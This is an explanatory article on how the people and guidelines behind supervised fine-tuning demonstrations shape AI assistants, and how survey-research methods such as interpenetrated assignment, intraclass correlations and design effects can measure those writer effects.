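# How Demonstration Writers and Their Guidelines Shape AI Assistants, and How Survey Methods Can Measure It

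## Demonstration writers and survey interviewers

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT starts as a base model, a language model that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train it further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. In part of this training, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are example answers to example prompts. People write some of the demonstrations, and other language models write the rest. These writers usually work from a guideline, a document that describes how the assistant should answer.

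A writer's style, beliefs and reading of the guideline may all end up in the assistant. Measuring how much they do is closely related to a problem survey researchers have worked on for about a century, which is how much the interviewer and the script can shift people's answers.

### From base model to assistant

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. Its base model, GPT-3, followed instructions poorly. It responded to a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog with three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to train GPT-3 to follow instructions better.

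In the first step, contractors wrote demonstrations and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token the writer used next, and the loss is small when those probabilities are high. The details vary by project. For example, *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish model, describes a version that also counts the prompt's tokens, at a fifth of the weight. The formula does not distinguish the substance of an answer from its style. If a writer opens every reply by restating the question, the tokens in that restatement count as much as the tokens that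 state the facts.

The other two steps are a form of preference optimization, which raises the probability of answers that people judge better than others. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. The difference between two answers' scores gives the log odds that a contractor would prefer the first to the second. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to tune the SFT model to produce higher-scoring answers. Some later projects use direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. *Instella* (2025) describes SFT on 2.3 million prompt-and-answer pairs followed by direct preference optimization.

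Demonstrations keep some of their influence during preference optimization. Most of the answers that InstructGPT's contractors ranked came from models already fine-tuned on demonstrations. A penalty in the reinforcement-learning step also kept the model close to its SFT version. Some models are released after SFT alone. The SFT version of *ufakzeka-1*, for example, was released after three variants of preference optimization reduced conversation quality.

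### The people who write demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which model answers were better, and how well they wrote demonstrations for delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7, though the final choice was subjective. Nineteen contractors later answered an anonymous survey about themselves. About three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent (about four people) each.

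These contractors also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set. The other 1,430 came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers turned some of the contractors' prompts into several by combining one instruction with different sets of examples, so the number of independently written prompts is lower than the total. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens on contractors' prompts and 88 on customers' prompts.

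The researchers amended the guideline as the project went on and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. While the contractors were producing training data, the guideline put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers reversed that order. To work out how the guideline affected InstructGPT, one has to know which version a given writer was following at the time.

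Hiring people for this work has since become an industry. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes how Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help train models. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of more than $130 each, as Lora Kelley reported in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Top rates are far higher. The $400 figure in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) comes from an advertisement for attorneys.

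A feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, excerpted in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, describes a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, then the chatbot's ideal response to each, then a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. One of them, Katya, never learned whose model she was training. A fuller Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), adds that her managers spoke only of "the client", that each task took hours, and that other workers later reviewed the results. A writer in that position can rely on little besides the guideline and her own idea of a good answer.

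Language models now write many demonstrations too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes model-generated data as a core component of alignment training. For example, Beam's developers often took answers from older versions of their own model and, for some long documents, from an openly available model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Developers use models partly because expert-written examples are slow and labor-intensive to produce, as *PIKA* (2025) describes.

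### How interviewers affect survey answers

Survey interviewers list the housing units to sample, persuade people to take part and ask the questions, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020). *Explaining Interviewer Effects*, a synthesis of the literature, traces errors through each of these tasks and the processing of the data. InstructGPT's contractors similarly influenced which questions the assistant learned to answer, as well as how it answered them, because they wrote prompts and skipped any whose meaning was very unclear.

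Survey organizations try to limit the interviewer's influence through standardized interviewing. The interviewer reads each question exactly as written, records the answer as given, and follows up an inadequate answer without suggesting a better one. In practice, interviewers often misread questions or steer people towards an answer, and respondents may react to an interviewer's age, sex, race or tone of voice.

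The resulting errors take two forms. Bias occurs when all interviewers push answers in the same direction. If everyone working on a survey about drinking sounds disapproving, respondents report less drinking, and hiring more interviewers of the same kind will not help. Variance occurs when interviewers affect answers differently. If only some of them sound disapproving, the survey's average depends on who did the interviews, and spreading the work over more people makes the average more stable. Survey researchers usually express this variance as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance in answers that lies between interviewers.

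Bias is harder to detect than variance. Comparing interviewers with one another reveals variance, but not a bias they all share. Detecting a shared bias requires an outside comparison, such as a record of the true answers or a second group of interviewers working from a different script.

Demonstration writers can introduce both variance and bias. Some write long answers and others short ones, which is variance. A guideline that tells everyone to acknowledge uncertainty creates bias in the statistical sense, even if the developer wants that result. OpenAI's screening test probably reduced variance and increased bias, because choosing candidates who agreed with the researchers would make the contractors more alike and move the whole group towards the researchers' views.

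The contractors' rankings were fairly similar. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's preferences with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the contractors whose rankings they were trained on. But ranking answers leaves less room for personal style than writing them, so demonstrations could well differ more between contractors.

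Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the survey researcher's way of thinking into a formula for labels, the judgments that people attach to training data. They write the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is the error due to the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is a stable tendency of the annotator, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is temporary noise from causes such as fatigue. The spread of $\rho_i$ across annotators corresponds to variance, and its average corresponds to a bias they share. The formula fits demonstrations less well, since a request for a story about a wise frog has no true answer. An investigator can still apply it to a measurable trait of the text, such as its length or the number of hedging phrases, but must then choose a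 standard to use as $\mu_j$. Bias then means departure from that standard.

### Matching the roles

| In a survey | In training an assistant | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Guideline | A questionnaire fixes the interviewer's words; a guideline leaves the wording to the writer |
| Interviewer | Demonstration writer | An interviewer draws the answer from someone else; a writer composes it |
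| Recorded answer | Demonstration | Most survey answers fit a short list of options; a demonstration is free text |
| Survey estimate | Assistant's behavior | An estimate follows from the answers by a known formula; behavior emerges from training |

The most important difference is that interviewers draw out answers, while demonstration writers compose them. A survey respondent has an income or an opinion before the interviewer arrives, and the interviewer's influence distorts the record of it. A demonstration has no respondent, so the answer comes from the writer's judgment, which is what a developer pays for when it hires a lawyer at $400 an hour. A writer effect is therefore not automatically an error, and someone has to decide which writer effects the assistant should keep.

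A survey percentage is an average, so a researcher can calculate how far one interviewer moved it. In SFT, disagreement among demonstration writers can make the assistant inconsistent or have no visible effect, depending on how the assistant chooses its output. Suppose that three in ten demonstrations for some kind of prompt use a bulleted list. A model that fits this data perfectly gives lists a probability of 0.3. If the developer has the assistant sample from its probabilities, users see lists about three times in ten, but if the assistant always takes the most probable option, they may never see one.

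### Labeling as a kind of survey

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that collecting labels resembles running a web survey and that survey methods can improve those labels. They use "labels" for everything from boxes around objects in photographs to ratings of chatbot answers. Like a survey respondent, a labeler sees a prompt and a set of choices, and may take the same shortcuts. Respondents tend to skip instructions, settle for the first acceptable option, and leave out less common items when a question's examples mention only common ones.

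Their best evidence is an experiment by Christoph Kern and colleagues, who asked people to mark tweets as hate speech or offensive language. When the two questions appeared on separate screens, people marked more tweets, and models trained on their labels performed better. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a 2026 course for survey researchers by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, gives figures for five versions of the task. The share of tweets marked offensive ranged from 52 to 59 percent, and the balanced accuracy of the trained models (accuracy averaged over the two classes) ranged from 77 to 80 percent. But these people were choosing labels, and the layout of a form might affect free writing much less, or much more.

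Eckman and colleagues concede several differences between labeling and surveys. Survey respondents answer many different questions and stop when the questions run out, whereas labelers repeat a similar task and often decide when to stop. Survey questions are mostly about the respondents themselves, while labeling tasks more often concern something else, such as an image or a product review, although ratings of chatbot answers come closer to personal opinion. Survey researchers aim to estimate something about a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, but developers want patterns that predict labels for unlabeled items. Eckman and colleagues therefore argue that the labels on any single item need not reflect the population's views, as long as the dataset as a whole does.

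Their comparison treats the labeler as a respondent. A demonstration writer resembles a respondent in one respect, because both have to understand a question, search their memory and form a judgment, and both may cut corners. For estimating writer effects, though, the interviewer is the better model. A respondent typically fills in a questionnaire once, so their quirks affect one record, while an interviewer handles many cases and may affect all of them in the same way. If InstructGPT's contractors had split the SFT training set evenly, each would have accounted for more than 300 demonstrations. The 2026 course allows for this view by pairing "interviewer effects" in surveys with "annotator effects" in labeling.

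### Two stages of estimation

Through demonstrations, a writer can influence the assistant only by way of the texts, so we can estimate that influence in two stages. The first is to estimate how the texts would differ if someone else had written them, or if the same person had followed another guideline. The second is to estimate how much that difference would change the trained assistant's behavior. Ouyang and colleagues called for research on both when they asked how instructions affect the data that contractors produce and "its ultimate effect on model behavior".

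For a single trait, such as the rate of hedging, the stages combine roughly as a product. Let $G$ stand for the strength of an instruction in the guideline, $D$ for the amount of the trait in the demonstrations, and $A$ for the amount in the assistant:

$$\frac{\Delta A}{\Delta G} \approx \frac{\Delta D}{\Delta G} \times \frac{\Delta A}{\Delta D}.$$

If the last factor, the pass-through ratio, is near zero, even a guideline that transforms the demonstrations will barely change the assistant. The product of the factors is only a guide, because an instruction to hedge may also change tone or length, and those changes may separately affect the assistant. Measuring how a guideline changes the demonstrations takes writers, prompts and a good design, all familiar to survey researchers. Measuring how the demonstrations change the assistant requires training several models, which has no close counterpart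 in survey work.

InstructGPT's hedging illustrates why the writers' influence is hard to identify in a finished assistant. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging from the rankings, because their instructions told contractors to reward epistemic humility. But hedging in the demonstrations could have produced the same behavior. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to count the hedges in the demonstrations and compare the finished model with one whose training stopped at SFT.

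## Assigning prompts so that writer effects can be separated

Suppose one person writes demonstrations that answer medical questions, and another writes demonstrations that answer questions about cooking. If the first person averages three hedging phrases per answer and the second averages one, the difference may come from the people, the topics or both. Counting more answers will not help if each person still writes about only one topic. Statisticians say that the writer and the topic are confounded.

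Surveys have the same problem when each interviewer works in a different district. High reported incomes may mean that the district is rich or that its interviewer encourages people to round up. Many survey organizers accept this to save on travel. For example, the US National Survey of Family Growth keeps each interviewer in a single area. According to *The anchoring method* (2022), a paper on coping without random assignment, interviewer variance can't be estimated directly under such designs.

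Writers and prompts can become confounded when a developer sends medical prompts to doctors, when writers pick the prompts they like from a shared queue, or when writers invent the prompts, as InstructGPT's contractors mostly did. If the same person wrote a prompt and its demonstration, an investigator cannot separate that person's writing habits from their taste in questions.

### Interpenetrated assignment

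The standard solution comes from the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who described it in 1946. Fienberg and Tanur (1987), in *Experimental and Sampling Structures*, describe his use of it in a survey of factory workers' economic conditions. Mahalanobis divided an industrial area into five subareas. In each subarea he drew five independent random samples of workers, one for each of his five interviewers, so every interviewer worked in all five subareas rather than just one. This produced five estimates of the same conditions, one per interviewer. If the estimates differed by more than chance would explain, the interviewers were responsible.

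The method is called interpenetrated assignment because the interviewers' samples cover the same ground. To see why it works for demonstrations, let $w_i$ be writer $i$'s habitual amount of hedging, $\bar p_i$ the average amount that writer $i$'s prompts call for, and $\bar e_i$ the average of whatever else varies from answer to answer. The difference between two writers' averages is then

$$\bar y_1 - \bar y_2 = (w_1 - w_2) + (\bar p_1 - \bar p_2) + (\bar e_1 - \bar e_2).$$

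The investigator wants to estimate the first term. If writers choose their own prompts, the second term can be large, and having them answer more prompts won't shrink it. Random assignment leaves the second term to chance, so it shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The spread of answers within each writer's work shows how large it is likely to be. For example, if the number of hedges per answer has a standard deviation of 2 and each writer answers 50 prompts, the averages of two writers with identical habits will typically differ by about 0.4 hedges per answer by chance. An average gap of two hedges per answer would then be strong evidence that the writers differ.

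A small amount of sharing is enough in principle. Biemer and Stokes (1984), in *An Improved Procedure for Estimating the Components of Response Variance*, give two conditions that are together sufficient. The first is that every area contains at least two people questioned by the same interviewer, which almost any survey satisfies. The second is that at least one area also contains two people questioned by different interviewers. But a survey that only just meets the second condition compares one pair of interviewers, which provides little evidence about interviewers in general. Biemer and Stokes describe estimates from small numbers of interviewers as "notoriously unstable".

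### The US census studies

The US Census Bureau began studying its enumerators, who went door to door with the census form, at about the time Mahalanobis published his method. In May 1948 it tested self-enumeration, in which households fill in the form themselves, in Little Rock and North Little Rock, Arkansas. The test provided information on response rates and costs, according to the National Academies' *Envisioning the 2020 Census* (2010). The bureau then built experiments into the 1950 census. The report describes ten district offices in Ohio and Michigan that departed from the normal procedure. Four assigned work so that the bureau could compare enumerators, and the other six tested alternative procedures, including self-enumeration.

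The bureau's experiments showed that a single enumerator's errors tended to go in the same direction, according to *Morris Howard Hansen*, Waksberg and Goldfield's (1996) memoir of the statistician who led this research. An enumerator who consistently misread a question could ruin the answers to it for a whole area. Self-enumeration substantially reduced this kind of error and made the answers to most questions more accurate. Waksberg and Goldfield credit the studies with the bureau's move from door-to-door canvassing to a census largely by mail.

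The 1960 census relied mainly on householders to supply the data. In *The Pros and Cons of "Self-Enumeration"*, the demographer Donald Bogue (1965) was not convinced that this had improved the data. He accepted that enumerators introduced bias and variance, and noted that a fairly small group of them caused most of these errors. But he concluded that householders left more questions unanswered and made no fewer classification errors, and that the poorest groups apparently made more. He thought the evidence was too thin to prefer either method. Self-enumeration also promised to be cheaper and faster, so the enumerator studies were probably only part of the reason for the change.

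A developer cannot copy the bureau's remedy, since demonstrations have no respondents, but it can keep one person's misreading from affecting a whole subject. If one doctor answers every question about drug doses and misunderstands the guideline, all the dosing demonstrations will share the mistake, and no one will be able to detect it from the data. Splitting the questions at random among five doctors limits the mistake to a fifth of the demonstrations and makes it stand out from the rest. Bogue's small group of error-prone enumerators is also a reason to look at each writer's results individually, since a modest overall variance could come from two or three people whose results differ greatly from the others'.

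### Randomizing within areas

Sending every interviewer everywhere is expensive when interviews take place in people's homes. A common compromise is to choose small areas, send two or more interviewers to each, and randomly assign homes to interviewers within each area. The investigator then compares interviewers only with others in the same area.

Schnell and Kreuter (2003), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, used this design across Germany for a survey on fear of crime. They drew 160 election districts at random. Members of the research group walked through each district to list addresses, then divided the list randomly among several surveys, including two face-to-face surveys run by different institutes. In each district, one interviewer from each of these two institutes worked on a random share of the list, and no interviewer worked in more than one district. Schnell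 and Kreuter judged that sending interviewers to several distant districts would have been considerably more expensive.

The main analysis covered 118 questionnaire items, 2,280 respondents and 264 interviewers in 132 districts. For each item, Schnell and Kreuter added the variance between interviewers to the variance between districts and calculated the interviewers' share of the sum. That share averaged 77 percent, with a median of 82 percent. This is surprising for questions about crime, since neighbors are exposed to the same crime.

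The share varied widely between questions. For home ownership it was only about 13 percent, because owners and tenants tend to live in different places and know which they are. For the distance to the nearest train station it was 67 percent. That question has a factual answer, but respondents had to estimate it without a list of options. Sensitive questions averaged 84 percent, against 69 percent for other questions, and questions of opinion averaged 83 percent, against 71 percent for questions of fact. Open questions also averaged higher than closed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schnell and Kreuter argue that interviewers have most influence where respondents have no firm answer in mind and look for help interpreting the question.

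If writers are similar, their effects will be larger on requests for advice or opinion than on requests for a date or a formula. Each writer's random share of prompts should therefore include both kinds, and the investigator should report writer effects separately for each.

In the German design, the two interviewers in a district always came from different institutes, and the statistical model had no separate term for the institute. Any consistent difference between the institutes, for example in training, would therefore have counted as variance between interviewers. A developer that hires writers through two staffing companies would have the same problem if each company supplied one writer per group. The developer could avoid it by including at least two writers from each company in every group.

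Demonstration writers work online, so they are easy to mix across prompts, just as telephone interviewers are easy to assign to respondents anywhere. But expertise limits which prompts a writer can take, much as distance limits which respondents a field interviewer can visit.

### People who refuse and prompts that writers skip

Random assignment gives interviewers comparable lists of people to approach, but it does not guarantee that they end up interviewing comparable people. Olson and colleagues note that refusal rates differ widely between interviewers, partly because of how they sound and behave when they ask for the interview. If one interviewer persuades mostly retired people and another mostly students, their results will differ even if both record every answer perfectly.

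West and Olson (2010) examined this possibility in a telephone survey of people sampled from divorce records. Interviewers received cases approximately at random, and the researchers had the true values for several of the answers. For each interviewer, comparing the true values for the people who took part with those for everyone on the interviewer's list shows the error due to who agreed to talk. The error that arose during the interview is the difference between respondents' answers and their own true values. The researchers found that where interviewers' results differed substantially, the cause could be who agreed to talk.

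A later German study by West, Conrad and colleagues points the other way. The researchers sampled employed people from administrative records, randomly assigned them to interviewers, and randomly assigned each interviewer to use a standardized or conversational style. In both styles, errors in the answers were usually the larger source of variance between interviewers, though differences in who took part mattered for some measures, especially respondents' age in the conversational group. The balance between these two sources varies by study and question, so an investigator has to check it each time.

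A prompt that the writer skips or rejects is the counterpart of a refusal in a survey. Suppose two writers both use four hedges in a medical answer and one in any other, and each receives 50 prompts, 10 of them medical. The first writer answers everything and averages 1.6 hedges per answer. The second skips the medical prompts and averages 1.0. An investigator who looked only at the finished demonstrations would wrongly conclude that the first writer hedges 60 percent more.

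The skipping still affects the assistant, because it leaves fewer careful medical answers in the training data. Passing the skipped prompts to someone else would fix this, but advising the first writer to hedge less would be a mistake. An investigator therefore needs to estimate separately which prompts each writer answers and how the writer answers them.

Skipped prompts are easier to correct for than survey refusals. Survey researchers rarely know much about the people who refuse, but a developer has the full text of every skipped prompt and can compare the prompts a writer received with those the writer answered. If a writer skipped only some of the medical prompts, the investigator can give more weight to the medical prompts the writer did answer. This assumes the skipped prompts resembled the answered ones, which may be wrong if the writer avoided the hardest. If the writer skipped all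 the medical prompts, weighting can't show how that person would have answered them.

The study also needs a rule for replacing prompts. In the German crime survey, the institutes received spare addresses, but interviewers had to try each original address at least four times before using a spare. Without such a rule, writers can swap difficult prompts for easier ones, and the assignment is no longer random. A developer could require a written reason for each skip and send the skipped prompt to another randomly chosen writer, while keeping it on the first writer's list for the analysis.

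### A layout for 40 writers

A developer with 40 writers and 2,000 prompts could divide the writers into eight blocks of five and give each block 250 prompts. Within each block, it would randomly assign 50 prompts to each writer. It would then randomly pick five prompts from each writer's share and assign each to a second writer in the same block, so that 25 prompts per block, or 200 in all, have two answers. Each writer would produce 55 demonstrations, for a total of 2,200, and every pair of writers in a block could have two or three prompts in common.

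The random split within blocks makes it possible to estimate the writer effect. A block of five writers provides four independent comparisons, so eight blocks provide 32. The number of writers matters as well as the number of prompts, because doubling everyone's workload would measure these 40 people's habits more precisely but add no information about how much other writers might differ.

The second answers separate the effect of the prompt from other variation within a writer's work. With one answer per prompt, an investigator who sees a writer hedge a lot in one answer and little in the next cannot tell whether the prompts caused the difference or the writer was inconsistent. When two people answer the same prompt, any similarity between their answers beyond the block's general level reflects the prompt. For example, if the variance within each writer's work is 4.0 (the standard deviation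 of 2 used earlier, squared), the second answers might show that 2.5 comes from the prompts and 1.5 from everything else.

That remaining 1.5 still combines a writer's particular reaction to a particular prompt, such as a nurse's extra caution about children's medicines, with variation that would appear even if the same writer answered the same prompt again. To separate the two, the developer could ask some writers to answer a few of their prompts again several weeks later. Survey researchers use repeat interviews for a similar purpose, but respondents may remember their first answers, and writers might too.

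If the developer assigns both writers and prompts to blocks at random, writers in different blocks can be compared too, and the blocks can later serve as random groups of writers for training separate models. If each block covers one subject, comparisons between writers remain sound within a subject, but any difference between the medical and legal blocks combines the effects of the subject and the writers. Giving ten general prompts to all 40 writers would add 400 demonstrations and let the investigator compare doctors with lawyers on the same prompts.

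For the comparisons to be fair, the second writer should not see the first answer or know which prompts are repeats. Each writer should receive prompts in random order, since people may tire or improve with practice. If the guideline changes partway through, every writer should complete part of their share under each version. Otherwise a writer who left before the change will seem to have unusual habits when they were only following older instructions.

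### When expertise decides who answers

A developer that needs reliable medical demonstrations will send the prompts to writers with medical training. Survey organizations make similar choices when they give difficult respondents to their most experienced interviewers. These interviewers may then appear to get the worst results. *The anchoring method* calls the resulting similarity among one interviewer's cases "spurious" because it comes from how the organization assigned the cases.

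The best option is to randomize among the people qualified for each subject. If only doctors may answer medical prompts, for example, the developer can divide those prompts at random among five doctors. If seniority also matters, the developer can first sort the prompts by difficulty and then randomize within each level, provided at least two people work at every level. The developer can then measure differences among doctors, but not between doctors and other writers on medical questions.

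Sometimes a developer can mix writers in only part of the project. Biemer and Stokes developed a method for surveys with a similar limit, where interviewers share areas in a random selection of blocks and work alone in the others. Where interviewers work alone, the averages for different areas vary because of both the areas and the interviewers. Where they share the work equally, every area's average contains the same mix of interviewers, so the averages vary because of the areas but not the interviewers. Subtracting the variation in the shared blocks from the variation in the others gives an estimate of interviewer variance. Biemer and Stokes combined this with the direct comparison of interviewers inside the shared blocks, which makes the estimate more stable.

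The subtraction assumes that interviewers were randomly assigned to the areas they worked alone. Biemer and Stokes tolerated small departures from random assignment for administrative convenience. Sending legal prompts to lawyers is a large departure, so a developer that assigns prompts by expertise should rely only on the shared blocks.

If no two writers answered the same prompt, writer effects can be separated from prompt effects only by statistical adjustment. This usually means comparing writers after allowing for recorded features of their prompts, such as subject and length, which works only if those features capture every relevant difference between the prompts. *The anchoring method* proposes adjusting for variables that interviewers could not have influenced but that predict the answer of interest. Its main example uses age, gender, race and education as anchors for people's ratings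 of their own health. For demonstrations, an investigator could have one language model answer every prompt and use the number of hedges in its answers as the anchor, because the writers could not have influenced those answers. *The anchoring method* acknowledges that its largest limitation is the difficulty of finding anchors that are both free of interviewer error and strongly related to the outcome. If the model's hedging predicts the writers' hedging only weakly, much of the difference between prompt subjects will still look like a difference between writers.

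### Records to keep

All of these analyses depend on information that is easy to save during the work and often impossible to reconstruct later.

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Writer ID, with staffing company | To group demonstrations by person and detect differences between companies |
| Original assignment and how it was made | To confirm that chance decided it, and to analyze prompts by the person who first received them |
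| Skipped prompts, with reasons | To separate which prompts a writer answers from how the writer answers them |
| Guideline version | To avoid mistaking a change of instructions for a difference between writers |
| Time spent and order of work | To detect haste, fatigue and learning |
| Text before and after review, with reviewer ID | To separate the writer's habits from the reviewer's |

The developer should assign finished demonstrations to reviewers at random, just as it assigns prompts to writers. If one reviewer edits all of a block's demonstrations and removes every hedge, the block's five writers will look more alike than they are. If each writer has a different reviewer, the investigator will mistake the reviewers' habits for the writers'. The developer should also keep the unedited text so that the investigator can measure the writers' work before review.

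## Measuring how much demonstrations differ by writer

Random assignment makes writers comparable. To measure how much they differ, an investigator first has to turn each demonstration into a number. Counting words, hedging phrases or contractions is easy, but measuring stance is harder. For example, people or a language model must rate on a scale how strongly each answer about nuclear power favors building more plants. Raters have their own habits, so each should rate a random share of every writer's answers without knowing who wrote them.

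### A model for one feature

Let $y_{ijk}$ be the amount of hedging in the $k$th answer that writer $i$ gives to prompt $j$. A mixed model splits it into five parts:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + p_j + w_i + (wp)_{ij} + e_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $p_j$ is the extra hedging due to the prompt, and $w_i$ is the writer's general hedging habit. The interaction $(wp)_{ij}$ is the writer's specific reaction to that prompt, and the residual $e_{ijk}$ is whatever would change if the same person answered the same prompt again. The model is "mixed" because it treats $\mu$ as a fixed number and the other terms as random draws with a mean of zero. Treating writers as random draws makes sense if the investigator wants to learn about writers of this kind, not only the people on this project.

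Each random term has a variance, and the intraclass correlation is the writers' share of the total:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_{wp}^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

In the earlier layout for 40 writers, prompts accounted for a variance of 2.5 and everything else within a writer's work for 1.5. Suppose repeat answers split the 1.5 into 0.9 for the interaction and 0.6 for the residual, and the variance between writers is 1.0. The total is then 5.0 and the ICC is 0.2. Some researchers leave the prompt variance out of the denominator because they want to compare answers to the same prompt. The same data would then give an ICC of 1.0/2.5, or 0.4, so anyone who publishes an ICC should specify the denominator.

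The simplest way to estimate the writer variance is to subtract the variance due to chance from the variance of the writers' averages. If each writer answers 50 different prompts, the variance of the averages should be about 1.0 + 4.0/50, or 1.08. Subtracting the 0.08 due to chance leaves the writer variance of 1.0. If the averages happen to vary less than expected from chance alone, the result is negative, and investigators usually treat it as zero.

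*Interviewer Effects in Measuring Network Size Using a Single Name Generator* (Marsden, 2001) fitted a simpler version of the model to data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. In the survey, 193 interviewers asked people to name their good friends. The variance in the number of names was 0.502 between interviewers and 2.771 within them, so the ICC was 0.502/3.273, or 0.153. When Marsden treated the number of names as an ordered category instead of a quantity, the ICC fell to 0.112. The choice of scale will matter for demonstrations too. A few very long answers can dominate the variance of a raw word count, so the logarithm of length is often a better measure.

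Most of these interviewers worked in a single area, so some of the differences between them may reflect how sociable their areas were. Marsden checked this with a second random sample, in which many of the same interviewers asked people how many good friends they had. The ICC for that question was only 0.04 to 0.05, and adjusting for interviewer differences on it removed about a tenth of the interviewer variance in the naming question. Much of the rest probably came from how interviewers asked for names, such as how hard they pressed for more.

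### Estimating one writer's habits

The model also helps to identify unusual individuals. Marsden's interviewers had between 1 and 38 respondents each, and their averages covered the whole possible range, from no friends to more than five. Many of the extreme averages came from a handful of interviews. Marsden therefore calculated "shrunken" estimates, which pull each interviewer's average towards the overall mean. The share of the original deviation that an interviewer with $m$ interviews keeps is

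$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With an ICC of 0.153, shrinkage keeps 15 percent of the deviation from the overall average for an interviewer with one interview and 87 percent for an interviewer with 38. After shrinkage, Marsden's interviewer averages ranged from 1.8 to 4.5 friends. A developer looking for writers who have misread the guideline could use the same method to avoid singling out a newcomer over three odd answers.

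### The design effect

Suppose the developer wants to know how much hedging its guideline produces on average, across all the writers it might have hired. It has $k$ writers who each answer $m$ different prompts. If the total variance is $\sigma^2$, the variance of the dataset's average is

$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{km} = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of this variance to the variance the average would have if a different person had written each demonstration.

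Olson and colleagues give a survey example with an ICC of 0.02 and 50 interviews per interviewer. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98, so the variance of the average almost doubles. Its standard error, the square root of the variance, rises by about 40 percent.

In an invented writing project with an ICC of 0.3, 40 writers produce 500 demonstrations each. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.3, or about 151, so the 20,000 demonstrations estimate average hedging only as precisely as about 133 demonstrations by 133 different people. With the same workload, even the survey example's ICC of 0.02 would reduce the 20,000 demonstrations to the equivalent of about 1,800.

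More demonstrations per writer shrink only the second term on the left of the formula. The first term depends on the number of writers. With an ICC of 0.3, the options compare as follows:

| Writers | Demonstrations each | Total | Design effect | Equivalent number by different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 15.7 | 127 |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 150.7 | 133 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 300.7 | 133 |
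| 80 | 250 | 20,000 | 75.7 | 264 |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 15.7 | 1,274 |

With an ICC of 0.3, 40 writers can never provide the equivalent of more than 40/0.3, or about 133, independent demonstrations, however much they write. InstructGPT's contractors would have come very close to that ceiling if they had had that ICC and each written an equal share of the SFT training set. Hiring more people raises the ceiling, but the developer may then have less time to train and supervise each of them. Doubling the number of writers from 40 to 80 gains almost nothing if the variance between writers also doubles.

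This loss of precision applies when the 20,000 texts are used to estimate how much another 40 people from the same pool would have hedged. Counting the hedges still gives the exact average for the texts themselves. The loss also differs by feature, since each has its own ICC. The same dataset might be equivalent to 133 independent demonstrations for hedging and many thousands for the accuracy of dates.

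### Unequal workloads

If some people write much more than others, the average workload understates the problem. The $m$ in the design effect should then be

$$m^* = \frac{\sum_i m_i^2}{\sum_i m_i},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of demonstrations by writer $i$. This is the expected workload of the person who wrote a randomly chosen demonstration. Suppose four of the 40 writers produce 3,200 demonstrations each and the other 36 produce 200 each. The total is still 20,000 and the average is still 500, but $m^*$ is 2,120. The design effect rises to about 637, and the dataset is worth only about 31 independent demonstrations.

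An investigator can undo most of this reduction by averaging the 40 writers' averages, which gives each person equal weight and brings the equivalent number back to about 132. SFT doesn't correct for this, because its training loss counts every token. If everyone's answers are equally long, the four busiest writers supply 64 percent of the training signal. To correct for this, the developer would have to limit those four writers' output or give their demonstrations less weight.

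Real projects can be even more lopsided. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a volunteer project that collected 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied everything, and Zulu and Sindhi had only one contributor each. No statistical method can separate the typical features of Zulu answers from that one person's habits.

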